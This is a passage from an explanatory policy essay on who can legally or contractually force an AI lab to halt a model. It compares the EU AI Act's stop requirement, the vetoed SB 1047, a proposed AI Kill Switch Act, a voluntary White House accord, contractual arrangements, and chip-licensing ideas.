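| AI Kill Switch Act | A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, not law by early October | Not expressly |
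| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | No; it says nothing about halting |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that a person can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. It doesn't define a safe state, and it gives no public authority the power to press the button. "High-risk" refers mainly to uses such as hiring and credit, so being powerful is not enough to make a model inside a lab high-risk. The article covers oversight while a system is in use, not during training. Companies also have more time to comply than the original law gave them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

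SB 1047 came closest to what an emergency halt inside a lab would need. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, covering training, the model itself and every derivative under their control. They would also have had to state in advance when they would shut down, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

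The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. The secretary of homeland security could order such steps after a defined incident. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and records. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile.

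Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting. The bill also responds to an incident that has already happened, so an alarming test result would not be enough to justify an order. The listed powers do not mention training. A regulator might argue that they cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces outputs as it attempts tasks, but the argument would be much weaker for pretraining.

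The White House accord recommends four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, who called it morally binding. The accord suggests that lawmakers might later turn these steps into rules, but for now it gives no one the power to stop a model. The government relied on export controls when it forced two models offline in June.

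### From a promise to an obligation

No American AI law lets an official stop a training run because it is dangerous, so a lab that wants to bind itself has to begin with something weaker. *Who Can Say No?* suggests that the lab start by publishing who holds each power to stop and what its drills found, which it can do without waiting for its rivals. Outsiders could then notice if the lab quietly dropped the arrangement, though they couldn't prevent it.

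A contract can give an outsider the right to stop specific work. It should set out how a disagreement moves from a named manager to the board and then to an independent body, with a deadline for each step. It also has to cover what happens if a lab withdraws, restructures or moves its work abroad when a stop threatens years of investment. Insurers, investors, cloud providers and customers could make continued supervision a condition of doing business with the lab. To protect the first labs to sign, the contract could delay the power to stop until a set number had joined, although a joint agreement would raise the antitrust problem again.

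Bank supervision in the United States developed partly from banks' checks on one another. Before the country had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. Supervision was later taken over by government under new laws. Banks had a strong reason to cooperate, because a panic at one could spread to the rest within days. AI labs have less reason to cooperate if they expect to gain customers from a rival's halt.

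For cases where agreement fails, Perez proposes a law that would let an oversight agency order computing providers and companies that host models to interrupt specified activity by AI agents when serious harm is imminent. Each order would include reasons, expire soon unless the agency renewed it, and state the conditions for resuming work and who could certify that they were met. Companies could ask for a quick review. Before deploying an agent, they would also have to agree on a plan that binds everyone whose help would be needed to stop it. Perez designed this law for agents that are already deployed, so a law for training runs would also need a definition like the one in SB 1047.

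Some researchers propose building the obligation to halt into the chips. A processor would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator kept renewing its licence. The lab could not then ignore an order to halt, but somebody would still have to decide when to refuse a renewal.
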